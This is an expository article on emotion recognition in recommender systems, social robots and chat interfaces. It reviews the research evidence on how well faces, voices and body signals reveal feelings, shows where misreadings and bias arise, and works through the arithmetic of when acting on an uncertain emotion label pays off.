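# Emotion recognition in recommender systems, social robots and interfaces: uses and risks

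## Emotion labels and the systems that use them

In computing, emotion recognition means estimating a person's emotional state from signals a machine can record, such as facial expressions, tone of voice, the wording of messages, pulse or patterns of clicks. Some software also changes its own behaviour according to the estimate. A music service may pick a calmer song, a robot may soften its reply, and a teaching program may slow down. Researchers call the wider field affective computing, from "affect", psychologists' term for emotions, moods and related states.

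*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a chatbot from ETH Zürich that connects a webcam to a language model. The software can estimate the reader's state while an answer is still appearing on the screen and adjust the rest of the answer accordingly. For example, if someone asks how neural networks learn and frowns at the second sentence, the chatbot can change the sentences that follow.

One neural network converts the webcam frames into numerical features. Another combines the last ten sets of features into seven probabilities, for a neutral face and for happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust and anger. Disgust is rarely the issue when someone reads an explanation, so the software converts the seven numbers into intensities for four more useful states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. The conversion weights come from DAiSEE, a collection of more than 9,000 short videos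 from online learning, in which annotators scored each of the four states from 0 to 3. The weight w(j,k) that links basic emotion k to state j is

w(j,k) = Σ L(i,j) · p(i,k) / Σ p(i,k)

where both sums run over the video clips i, L(i,j) is the annotators' score for state j in clip i, and p(i,k) is the probability of emotion k that the network computed for that clip. The weight from surprise to confusion is therefore an average confusion score in which the surprised-looking clips count most.

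A blink can distort a single reading, so the software averages each new reading with a running value. Normally the new reading gets a weight of one fifth and the running value four fifths. If the new reading exceeds the running value by more than 40%, the two get equal weight. For example, a running confusion value of 0.20 rises to 0.21 after a reading of 0.26, but to 0.35 after a reading of 0.50.

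The system then calculates a probability for each of the four states, which Schuchert and Holz call its belief. It first estimates how likely each state is from the previous belief and the chatbot's last action. It multiplies that estimate by how likely the current reading would be if the person were in that state, then rescales the four products to add up to one. In one of the paper's simulated dialogues, the belief is 0.57 for confused, 0.23 for engaged, 0.12 for frustrated and 0.08 for bored.

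The chatbot can carry on as before, give a concrete example, offer an analogy, simplify the wording, condense the material or adopt a more supportive tone. Each action has a stored value in each state. For each action, the system weights these values by its belief in each state and adds them up, then takes the action with the highest total. In the simulated dialogue, that action is to clarify. At the next sentence boundary, the system swaps in a small set of extra model weights trained to explain through examples, and the answer continues in the new style. The camera keeps recording the user's face as it reacts to the clarification. The system's belief that the user is engaged rises to 0.84, and the chatbot returns to its ordinary delivery.

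This cycle is an *affective loop*. The system senses a person, infers a state and chooses an action, which changes the state it senses next. *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It* (Argasiński, 2026) described it as a control loop in engineering terms and a dialogue in communicative ones, and listed tutors, calming applications, games and training simulators among its uses. The rule that turns the inferred state into an action is the *adaptation policy*. A programmer can write one by hand ("if frustration exceeds 0.7, offer help"), or software can learn one from data, as Aura's did. A *misfire* is an adaptation that a wrong label triggers, as when a reader frowns at the sunlight and the system offers an analogy.

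### Where the idea came from

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab, named the field of affective computing in 1995. Her technical report of that year, *Affective Computing*, defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Part of her argument came from neurology. Patients whose frontal-lobe damage has dulled their feelings can spend far too long on decisions that others make easily, which suggests that emotion helps people reason. If so, Picard argued, engineers should not leave it out of machines that deal with people.

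Her example was an imaginary computer piano teacher. A pupil who is pleased and playing well gets harder exercises. If the computer detects frustration along with many errors, it slows down and offers encouragement. Distress without playing errors is more ambiguous, because the cause might be a moving requiem or a stuck piano key. Three decades later, Aura follows much the same plan with a different subject and pupil.

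The proposal was poorly received at first. In *Affective Computing*, a memoir that reuses the title, Picard (2010) recalled that a journal rejected the report and that one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. She still renamed her research group after the idea and published a book on it in 1997. According to the art and media magazine Mediamatic (1997), the book claimed that genuinely intelligent computers would need to recognise and understand emotions, and even to have and express them. Recommenders, social robots and interfaces have mostly focused on recognising and expressing emotions.

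### What a label contains

An *emotion label* is a machine's estimate of a person's emotional state. It is either a category or a point on one or more scales, and it often comes with a confidence score. The label can only be an estimate because emotions are what Calvo and D'Mello (2010) call constructs, conceptual quantities that nobody can measure directly.

Categories are names such as anger or boredom. The best-known set, from the psychologist Paul Ekman, has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The usual scales are *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and *arousal*, how calm or activated it is (some papers call this "activation"). Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, give the example of excitement and relaxation, which are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Some systems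 add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control a person feels.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard format for such labels. Baggia, Pelachaud and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion Markup Language (EmotionML) 1.0*, designed it so that one program could pass an emotion label to another. The frowning reader's state might look like this:

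```xml
<emotion category-set="#learning-states"
         dimension-set="#fsre-dimensions"
         expressed-through="face">
  <category name="confused" value="0.7" confidence="0.57"/>
  <dimension name="valence" value="0.35" confidence="0.4"/>
  <dimension name="arousal" value="0.6" confidence="0.5"/>
</emotion>
```

Every number lies between 0 and 1. For a category, "value" is intensity, so 0.7 means fairly strong confusion. For valence, 0 is the most unpleasant, 0.5 is neutral, and 1 is the most pleasant. "Confidence" is the probability that the entry is correct. It is independent of the value, so a system can be nearly certain of mild confusion or unsure of intense confusion. The attribute "expressed-through" identifies the human channel (the face), not the sensor (the camera). The first two attributes point to vocabularies that the user must declare. EmotionML prescribes none, because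 scientists disagree about how many emotions there are and what to call them. But Baggia and colleagues warn against the common mistake of choosing a few intense states, such as anger and fear, without asking whether they suit the application.

### Emotion, mood and attitude

In everyday speech, "emotion" refers to several different kinds of state. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, proposed limiting the word to episodes in which several systems of the organism change together because the person has appraised an event as important to their concerns. The changes include the appraisal itself, bodily symptoms, impulses to act, facial and vocal expression, and subjective feeling. A *mood* is a longer, more diffuse state that can last for hours or days and need not have an identifiable cause. An *attitude* is a lasting disposition towards a particular thing or person. Scherer counted love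 as an attitude, though one that makes strong emotions more likely. The table gives some of the ratings Scherer used to distinguish the three, with everyday emotions such as anger and fear in the first column.

| | Emotion | Mood | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to a particular event | very high | low | very low |
| Speed of change | very high | medium | low |
| Intensity | high | medium | medium |
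| Duration | low | high | high |
| Effect on behaviour | very high | high | low |
| Example | anger at an insult | gloomy, listless | valuing, hating |

How long a system can rely on a label depends on whether it describes an attitude, an emotion or a mood. A star rating for a film records an attitude and will probably still hold next month. A label from a webcam frame describes an emotion that may be over in a minute. A reading of someone's mood could reasonably guide a whole evening's playlist.

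Researchers also distinguish between felt, expressed and perceived emotion. *Felt emotion* is what the person experiences, and researchers usually measure it by self-report. Argasiński, for example, had volunteers in a virtual-reality scenario rate their valence and arousal on nine-point scales. *Expressed emotion* is what shows in the face, voice or words. *Perceived emotion* is what observers think the person feels. An irritated shop assistant who smiles at a customer expresses cheerfulness, and the customer will probably perceive it. Most training labels record perceived emotion, so a system trained on them learns to predict what an observer would say, which may not match what the person feels.

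### From signals to labels

Aura uses the face as its signal. Software can also analyze the pitch, loudness and pace of a voice, as well as the words. For text, it can look up each word in a dictionary of emotional scores, or use a language model that takes whole sentences into account. Bodily signals require a sensor on the skin. Sweat raises the skin's electrical conductance, so conductance is a marker of activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Variation in the time between heartbeats is a marker of activity in the parasympathetic system, which calms the body. Argasiński recorded both signals with a low-cost device. The easiest signals to collect are by-products of ordinary use, such as clicks, watch time, browsing history and typing rhythm.

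Most systems turn a signal into a label with a classifier, a program that learns from examples that people have annotated. The annotators mark each recording with a state, such as bored or confused. The classifier starts with arbitrary weights, processes a recording and produces a probability for each state. A training procedure compares this output with the annotation and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. One common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the annotated state. If the annotators chose "confused" and the classifier gave confusion a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6; at 0.8 it falls to about 0.2. After many thousands of corrections, the classifier can label recordings that nobody has annotated.

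Wu and colleagues describe another approach, in which large language models take images, sound or bodily measurements together with a written question and generate a text answer. Depending on the question, the answer may be a category, a set of scores on the scales, or an explanation in sentences.

How common each state is among the examples also matters. The *base rate* of a state is how often it occurs in the setting where the system runs, and the examples may not match it. Schuchert and Holz had few long recordings of real users, so they set Aura's policy using about 25,000 sessions written by a language model. They deliberately included many unhappy learners (18.3% frustrated and 17.6% bored). People asking a chatbot for homework help may well be frustrated more or less often than that.

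### Context, feedback and goal

A system can use an emotion label in three ways. A label serves as *context* when it influences the system's next choice. For example, Aura's estimate that the reader is confused helps determine when the chatbot moves to a clarification.

A label serves as *feedback* when it helps evaluate a choice the system has already made. For example, persistent confusion after a clarification suggests that it failed, and rising engagement suggests that it worked. In a fast loop, the same reading can also serve as context for the system's next choice.

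A label serves as a *goal* when designers have the system choose actions that increase one state or reduce another. Aura's learning procedure rewarded engagement, penalized frustration, confusion and boredom, and applied a small penalty to each intervention so that the chatbot would not constantly interrupt itself. The value of an action in a given state is its immediate reward plus 0.95 times the best value obtainable from the next state. Schuchert and Holz computed these values once, from the simulated sessions, and the live chatbot does not update them.

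A system need not use emotion labels in all three roles. A playlist that asks "how are you feeling?" and picks songs accordingly uses a label only as context. A streaming service that estimated from viewers' faces how much they enjoyed a film, and dropped similar titles from their list if they didn't, would use labels as feedback. Only the goal role requires someone to decide which emotional state is desirable.

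### Recommenders, social robots and interfaces

A recommender system picks items, such as films, songs or products, that a person is likely to want. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) describes how these systems use emotion. The system builds a profile of the user's affective state from clicks, reviews, self-reports or a camera. It extracts emotional features from the items, such as the wording of reviews or the brightness and colour tone of a video. It then lists candidates in the conventional way and reorders them to suit the user's state. Emotion labels can enter this process when the user arrives, while they watch or listen, and when they leave. In one of the survey's examples, a film service offers action films to an excited user. This is *mood matching*, choosing content that fits the present mood. Offering something amusing to a sad user is *mood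 repair*, choosing content meant to improve the mood.

A social robot is a machine with a body that interacts with people through speech, gesture and expression. Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026), in *Closing the Affective Loop*, programmed a small commercial robot called Misty II to act as a sympathetic listener. The software transcribes the speaker's words and scores them for valence, arousal and dominance, using a dictionary of more than 20,000 English words that people have rated. A second program estimates emotion from the robot's camera images. The scores and the transcript go into a language model's prompt, and the model writes a spoken reply of at most fifteen words and picks an emotion for the robot to display. Another program turns that emotion into a sequence of movements. The software then scores the robot's words and movements the same way and adds the result to the next prompt.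 The result is *simulated empathy*, behaviour that looks like understanding or sharing a feeling and is produced from an emotion label.

An interface is whatever a person uses to operate a machine, from a dashboard to a chat window. Aura is an interface whose user has no direct say in the label. *MindMirror* (2026), a support system for people who work at computers, treats the detected state as a first guess. The worker can confirm it or replace it with their own report before the software stores it or uses it in reflection.

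## What an emotion label tells a machine about a person

When Aura labels a frowning reader "confused", the label is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

- Confusion usually shows on a person's face.
- The look on this reader's face is specific to confusion, and isn't just as common with concentration or bright sunlight.
- That look means the same thing for this reader, at home, as it did for the students in the training videos.
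- The software has measured the face correctly and matched it to the right examples.

Labels from a voice, a message or a heartbeat depend on the same premises, with a different signal in place of the face.

### How often feelings show on the face

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed psychological research on the face to test what they called the common view. On this view, each of Ekman's six emotions has its own pattern of facial movements, so an observer can recognize anger from a scowl and happiness from a smile.

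Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence linking faces to emotions by four criteria. *Reliability* is how often people make the expected face when they feel the emotion. *Specificity* is how well the face separates that emotion from everything else a person might be feeling or doing. *Generalizability* is whether reliability and specificity hold across studies, settings and cultures. *Validity* is whether the person making the face is actually in the expected emotional state, and they found that researchers almost never test this. For reliability, they adopted thresholds from earlier work, counting the expected face in 70% to 90% of cases as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

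The main evidence on reliability came from a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. In most of these studies, researchers exposed people to something meant to provoke an emotion and recorded their faces. On average, participants made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes. The figure ranged from 15% to 25% for individual emotions, so reliability was weak at best. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett put the figure for anger at about 25%. The rest of the time, angry people may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. A program that identifies anger only by a scowl would miss about three angry people in four.

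Results outside the laboratory are similar. Barrett and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers looked for the Duchenne smile in judo fighters who had just won a match. This smile wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is reputed to be the mark of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other showed it. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

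These percentages may be somewhat too low, because researchers have to assume that the insult or the film clip produced the intended emotion. A participant in the "anger" group who never got angry is counted as an angry person who didn't scowl. But this would have to happen very often for the true figure to be 70% rather than 25%.

### What else a scowl can mean

A program that labels a scowl as anger infers a feeling from a face, so its accuracy depends partly on how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments, and scowls in 25% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. (Only the 25% is a research finding.) That makes 25 angry scowls and 95 others, so the label would be right about one time in five. If the person scowled in only 1% of the other moments, there would be 19 other scowls, and the label would be right more than half the time.

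We don't know how often people make the face without feeling the emotion, because most of the pooled studies did not report it. There is reason to think the rate isn't tiny, since Barrett notes that people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues tested both reliability and specificity. Earlier experimenters had often told untrained volunteers to show how they look when angry, which invites a stereotype. Le Mau and colleagues instead used 604 portraits of professional actors by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given each actor a detailed scene to portray. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle.

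A group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated them for 13 emotions. The researchers assigned each scene to the emotion with the highest rating. Three trained coders then recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved. To compare an actor's face with the textbook expression, the researchers added the number of movements in each face, then divided twice the number of shared movements by that sum. The textbook happy face raises the cheeks and pulls up the corners of the lips. An actor who did both, and also parted the lips and dropped the jaw, would score 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.67.

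Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity, even though anger had the most scenes (128). Le Mau and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the scenes by their ratings, and chose the grouping with the most similar faces within each group. Of the 80 resulting groups, 34 had at least moderately similar faces. One of the 34 resembled the textbook fear face, and another resembled a blend of fear and surprise. The rest matched none of the standard expressions.

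Each portrait is a single frame showing what a skilled performer thinks a moment looks like, and nobody measured what the actors felt. Still, if actors who want an audience to understand them rarely use the textbook faces, an annoyed person alone at a laptop is unlikely to use them.

### Cultures, context and the case for more signals

Ekman drew much of his evidence from the Fore of Papua New Guinea, whom he visited in the 1960s. In one study he filmed Fore people showing how they would look in various emotional situations, and American students later chose an emotion word for each video. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger, but only 18% for fear. Later researchers got less support from other groups. When Trobriand Islanders, also from Papua New Guinea, labelled Ekman's photographs of the Fore, their labels matched his no more often than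 chance. They also tend to interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face, the textbook expression of fear, as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study of a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania, found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

These studies all examine what observers infer. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during real emotional episodes.

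Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. In one common design, participants hear a story about an angry person and choose between two photographs. They can often choose correctly by ruling out the smile. In another, they sort photographs into piles without any instructions about emotion. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* points out that a better-than-chance result in the first design disproves the idea that expressions are pure convention, while anything short of perfect sorting disproves a perfect match between faces and emotions. The link is real but imperfect, so both camps keep claiming to be right. Designers need to know how strong the link is, and for spontaneous faces the pooled studies found it to be weak.

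The most useful reply to Barrett came from Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner, who think the six emotions were the wrong test. Writing in the same journal, they agreed that faces and the six categories do not match one to one, but proposed measuring many more feelings and recording the voice, body and head along with the face. A fleeting smile with the head turned down may indicate embarrassment, but a program that sorts cropped faces into six categories would probably label it happiness.

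In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Keltner and others compared people's facial expressions with their reports of their own feelings, using 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to evocative clips. They found 12 dimensions of facial expression that varied with the feelings people reported. They also used a neural network to measure 36 kinds of movement, including putting a hand over the face. Similar movements accompanied similar feelings in all three regions, though many of the movements differed in intensity in Japan.

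This is better evidence than a match with an observer's opinion, because the faces were compared with the participants' own reports. It shows that faces carry more information than six categories capture. But all three regions are rich and industrialised, and a pattern across tens of thousands of videos doesn't make one person's face easy to interpret. Cowen and colleagues found very large individual differences in what people felt.

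Barrett and colleagues also expect context to help. They think facial movements could become diagnostic if researchers measured them together with the situation, the person's history and what happened a moment before. The actors study supports this. One group rated the actors' faces alone and another rated them alongside the scenes, and the scene affected which emotion people inferred. So both sides would distrust a label from one cropped webcam frame, and both would add information. Aura adds a little by taking account of the chatbot's last action, but it has no information about the sunlight.

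### What listeners hear and what speakers feel

Most training labels record perceived emotion, so *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) examines whether a model trained on these labels can predict the valence and arousal that speakers report in themselves.

Their measure of agreement is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2·cov(x,y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

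Here x stands for the model's predictions and y for the speakers' ratings. The covariance, cov(x,y), measures how much the two rise and fall together, and the variances measure how spread out each is. A CCC of 1 means that every prediction equals the rating, and 0 means no agreement. The ordinary correlation coefficient ignores constant errors. If three speakers rate their valence as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a model predicts 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.75 because every prediction is too high. If the model instead predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is still 1, but the CCC falls to 0.6 because the predictions stay too close to the middle.

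El-Tawil and colleagues trained the speech model WavLM and two text models on MSP-Podcast, a collection of 237 hours of podcast conversation labeled by observers. They tested the models on two other collections, MuSE and IEMOCAP. MuSE contains 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers rated their own state right after speaking. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations whose speakers rated themselves later, after watching their recordings. The table shows the CCCs for the speech model.

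| | Observers and speakers | Model and observers | Model and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On MuSE, the model predicted observers' ratings of a speaker's arousal fairly well, but did not predict the speaker's own ratings at all. The human observers had also failed to judge how aroused the speakers felt, so a better algorithm trained on the same labels would mostly agree more with the observers. For valence, the text models scored 0.62 to 0.64 against observers' ratings on MuSE, but only about 0.3 against the speakers' own. Further training on IEMOCAP's self-reports barely helped, and large language models without special training did no better. The highest score any model reached against MuSE speakers' own arousal ratings was 0.13.

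The results look much better on IEMOCAP, and El-Tawil and colleagues suspect this is because of the timing of the self-reports. Speakers who watch a recording of the conversation before rating their own emotions have the same evidence as an outside observer, so their ratings may partly describe how they looked. A system that reacts in the moment is closer to the MuSE situation.

Valence was much easier to predict when speakers were talking about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate each passage's personal significance from 1 to 5, based on criteria such as whether the events were real and whether they concerned the speaker. The same model's valence estimates reached a CCC of 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP for the most significant passages, 0.49 and 0.65 for passages one level lower, and near zero and about 0.25 for the least significant.

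The study's range of 0.6 to 0.8 is encouraging, but the top scores came from a language model that had not been trained on the observers' labels and had also supplied the significance ratings. The researchers manually checked a random tenth of those ratings for obvious errors. On the most significant passages in MuSE, two of the trained text models did about as well, with no statistically significant difference from the best score, so the result probably isn't a quirk of one model. It suggests that software could infer whether someone feels good or bad from their account of a divorce, but could infer very little from their request to turn the lights off.

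### When signals conflict

One remedy for a weak signal is to add another. Audio language models process recordings directly, so they have access to both the words and the tone of voice. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tested what happens when the words and tone conflict, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a flat, strained voice.

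In one study, researchers scored the words and the voice of each utterance for valence, arousal and dominance, using a word dictionary for the text and a neural network for the sound. They used the distance between the two sets of scores to measure how much the words and voice conflicted, and this measure agreed reasonably well with people's judgements. They then had three models label utterances from three collections: sentences written to express a particular emotion, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, and unscripted opinion videos.

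With a prompt that gave it rules for resolving conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-audio was right on the scripted sentences 94% of the time when words and voice agreed and 85% when they conflicted. Some of that gap has other causes, such as which emotions produce conflict. After controlling for those, Jing and Laban found that each standard deviation of extra conflict multiplied the odds of an error by 1.15 to 1.25, depending on the collection. At the upper end, an error rate of 20% would rise to about 24%. Only GPT-audio showed a statistically clear effect in all three collections. A weaker model, GLM-4-Voice, changed about a third of its answers on the scripted sentences when it was given the sound, but did not become more accurate.

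Conflicting signals can still be informative, though. Simple classifiers trained on the six scale values, three from the text and three from the voice, were more accurate when the two disagreed. The models also tended to make fewer errors on angry and sad speech when the words conflicted with the voice, perhaps because those two emotions sound distinctive. More signals can help, but a designer has to test whether the model combines them well, especially on the mixed messages people send when they are hiding something.

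Body signals can be a weak guide to how people say they feel, even though few people can fake a heartbeat. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025), Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues from Leiden and Marburg compared smartwatch data with what people reported. Nearly 800 students wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered questions on their phones four times a day (Athletech News, *Smartwatch stress scores rarely match reality, researchers say*). The watches were good at detecting how someone had slept, but their readings correlated only weakly with reported tiredness and stress (University of Marburg, *New publication about EMA*).

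The watch relies mainly on heart rate and its variation, which change for many reasons. According to the University of Marburg, the watch also cannot tell stress from happy excitement. The sensor measures something closer to arousal, while "stress" also implies an unpleasant state. A watch might therefore offer breathing exercises to someone enjoying a first date.

Self-reports are also incomplete. Someone may be tense without noticing it, and four answers a day miss a lot. The watch could therefore be right about the body despite a weak correlation, but its score is still a poor guide to what the wearer would call stress. In a statement from Leiden University (2025), one of the researchers recommended combining wearable data with self-reports, and doubted that any such data should be called "objective".

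### Who gets misread

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its general face service in 2022, but it is still worth testing whether ambiguous faces produce the largest gap, because most faces in daily use are ambiguous.

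Language models can carry stereotypes about emotion even when they work only from text. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, told five models to adopt the role of a man or a woman and name the emotion that an event would cause, such as a serious argument with a dear person. All five followed gender stereotypes, attributing more anger to men and more sadness to women. Developers have since replaced those models, and the gap may be smaller in current ones. A designer could check by sending a system the same sentence twice, changing only the speaker's gender.

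In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (2016), Brewer, Biotti and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic people pose emotions, then asked both groups to identify them. Observers recognised the autistic people's expressions less well, and autistic observers were no better at it than non-autistic ones. This suggests that autistic people's expressions vary from person to person and do not form a shared "autistic" style. If so, a separate classifier for autistic users wouldn't help much, and a system would have to learn each person's own expressions or ask them how they feel.

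Ordinary accuracy tests can miss bias in emotion labels. If annotators wrongly see more anger in Black faces, a classifier that copies their error scores higher than one that avoids it.

### What "90% accurate" measures

Imagine a widow who smiles as she greets guests at her husband's funeral but would say, if asked, that she is heartbroken. Software measures the smile in a video clip perfectly, and the classifier outputs "happy". Annotators who see only her face also label the clip "happy", so the test counts the classifier's output as correct.

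Children learn early to smile when they are disappointed. In an experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, preschoolers received a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. They smiled at the adult and said thank you, but they also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the gift. The face alone would have misled an observer, but posture, words and knowledge of what was in the box would have helped.

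An accuracy figure therefore depends on who or what supplied the correct answers. GPT-audio's best overall score was 91% on the scripted sentences, where the correct answer was the emotion each sentence was written to express. With a simpler prompt, the model scored 85% from the transcript alone. On the *Friends* dialogue it scored between 54% and 61%. For body signals, Wu and colleagues note that the label may come from the participant's own report or from the material the researchers presented. In the latter case, "fear" may mean only that someone was watching a frightening film.

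If a classifier agrees with observers on 90 of 100 clips, and the observers agree with the people in the clips on 60, then the classifier matches those people's own reports on between 50 and 70 clips. It matches 50 if all ten of its disagreements with the observers fall on clips where the observers were right, and 70 if all ten fall where the observers were wrong and the classifier chose what the person reported. A product with this classifier could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy and still be wrong about how its users feel 30% to 50% of the time.

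## When it pays to act on an uncertain label

An emotion label that is often wrong can still be useful if acting on it helps a lot when it is right and does little harm when it is wrong. Let p be the probability that the label is right. Let B be the benefit of acting on a right label and C the cost of acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it pays when

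pB > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C/(B + C).

If a correct adaptation does as much good as a misfire does harm, the label must be right more than half the time for acting on it to be worthwhile. If the misfire does four times as much harm as the correct adaptation does good, the threshold rises to 80%. The threshold can also be very low. *Effects of adaptation accuracy and magnitude in affect-aware difficulty adaptation* (Novak, Hass and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that watches drivers for drowsiness. Failing to warn a drowsy driver may lead to a crash, while a needless warning is only annoying. If a correct warning does 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the system should warn the driver whenever the chance of drowsiness exceeds 1%.

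Here p is the chance that the label matches what the person feels, not what an observer would say.

### Rare states and false alarms

Suppose a homework program tries to detect frustration, which is present in 5% of moments. The detector catches 80% of those moments and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, it correctly flags 40 of the 50 with frustration and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so about 30% of its 135 alerts are right. The table repeats the calculation for a setting where frustration is present in 20% of moments, and adds up the gains and losses from acting on every alert.

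| Per 1,000 moments | Frustration in 5% | Frustration in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 160 |
| False alarms | 95 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 67% |
| Net result if C equals B | −55B | +80B |
| Net result if C is a quarter of B | +16B | +140B |

If a misfire does as much harm as a correct response does good, the program should act in the 20% setting but not in the 5% setting. This detector's break-even base rate is one in nine, or about 11%. If a misfire does only a quarter as much harm, perhaps because the program merely asks whether the person wants help, the break-even base rate falls to about 3%, and the program should act in both settings.

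Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of the detector's usefulness. When users are frustrated in 5% of moments, the detector is right about 89.5% of the time. A program that never detected frustration would be useless, yet it would be right about 95% of the time.

Confidence scores have the same weakness, because a classifier learns how common each state is from its training examples. If a fifth of those examples show frustration, an alert like the ones above should come with a confidence of 67%. Among users who are frustrated 5% of the time, the same alert is right 30% of the time, but its confidence score is still 67%.

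### A right label can lead to a wrong action

The rule assumes that acting on a correct label helps. Novak and colleagues distinguish *classification accuracy*, how often the system recognizes the state, from *adaptation accuracy*, how often it takes the right action. Most systems have one fixed action for each state, which may not suit everyone in that state. For example, a small increase in assistance may help someone who is slightly overloaded but do little for someone who is overwhelmed.

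Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, describe a game-playing character called MAX that cheered when its human opponent won. Players found this odd coming from a competitor, even though cheering is a reasonable response to a happy person.

If a right label leads to a helpful action with probability q, and an unhelpful action does harm C whether or not the label is right, then pq replaces p in the rule. In the 20% setting, alerts are right 67% of the time. If the program's response helps 70% of frustrated people, the chance of a good outcome is 0.67 × 0.7, or about 47%, so acting is no longer worthwhile when B and C are equal.

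### Making systems misfire on purpose

Developers can estimate p from people's own reports, but C depends on how people react to misfires. Novak and various co-authors have studied these reactions by causing misfires deliberately. They use the Wizard of Oz method, in which participants believe that software is reading their state while the researchers control it. Participants regularly say whether they want a task to become harder, become easier or stay the same. The researchers make the software follow these requests in a fixed share of cases and go against them in the rest, so they know exactly how accurate the adaptation was.

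Novak, Nagle and Riener (2014), in *Linking Recognition Accuracy and User Experience in an Affective Feedback Loop*, tested this with an online game that adapted to players with 50% to 100% accuracy. Players were more satisfied when the adaptation was more accurate, but they didn't have more fun. However, over 40% of players dropped out, many more at the lower accuracies, so the players most annoyed by wrong adaptations may be missing from the results.

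McCrea, Geršak and Novak (2017) moved the experiment into a laboratory in *Absolute and Relative User Perception of Classification Accuracy*. Eighty people wore a sensor that supposedly let a game adapt to their brain activity, and each played twice, at different accuracies. This time accuracy correlated with fun (0.46) as well as satisfaction (0.56). The researchers tentatively suggested that 70% to 80% accuracy is acceptable for games.

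In the 2023 study, 112 students did a task more like work, using a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while responding to warning lights and spoken instructions. Each did three 11-minute sessions, and the software's accuracy rose by ten percentage points each time. Each increase raised students' sense of competence by about 0.5 on a scale from 2 to 14, and their reported workload by 1.3 on a scale from 6 to 60. The extra workload isn't necessarily bad, because most students wanted harder tasks and the more accurate software provided them. Accuracy had no detectable effect on enjoyment or tension.

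Students whose software started at 80% accuracy did not rate it higher than those whose software started at 50%. A company that surveys users who have tried only its own product may therefore not find out how often the product makes mistakes.

A wrong change of difficulty does little harm in these experiments, partly because it lasts a minute and the next change can undo it. The experiments also compare only different levels of accuracy, so they can't show how low accuracy must fall before people would be better off with no adaptation.

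### Misreading a feeling

Responding wrongly to someone's feelings may do more harm than choosing the wrong difficulty level. *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (Cramer, Goddijn and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 133 people who watched videos of a robot with a person in a good or bad situation. The robot's response fitted the person's feelings, was neutral, or was wrong. Viewers trusted the robot less when its response did not fit.

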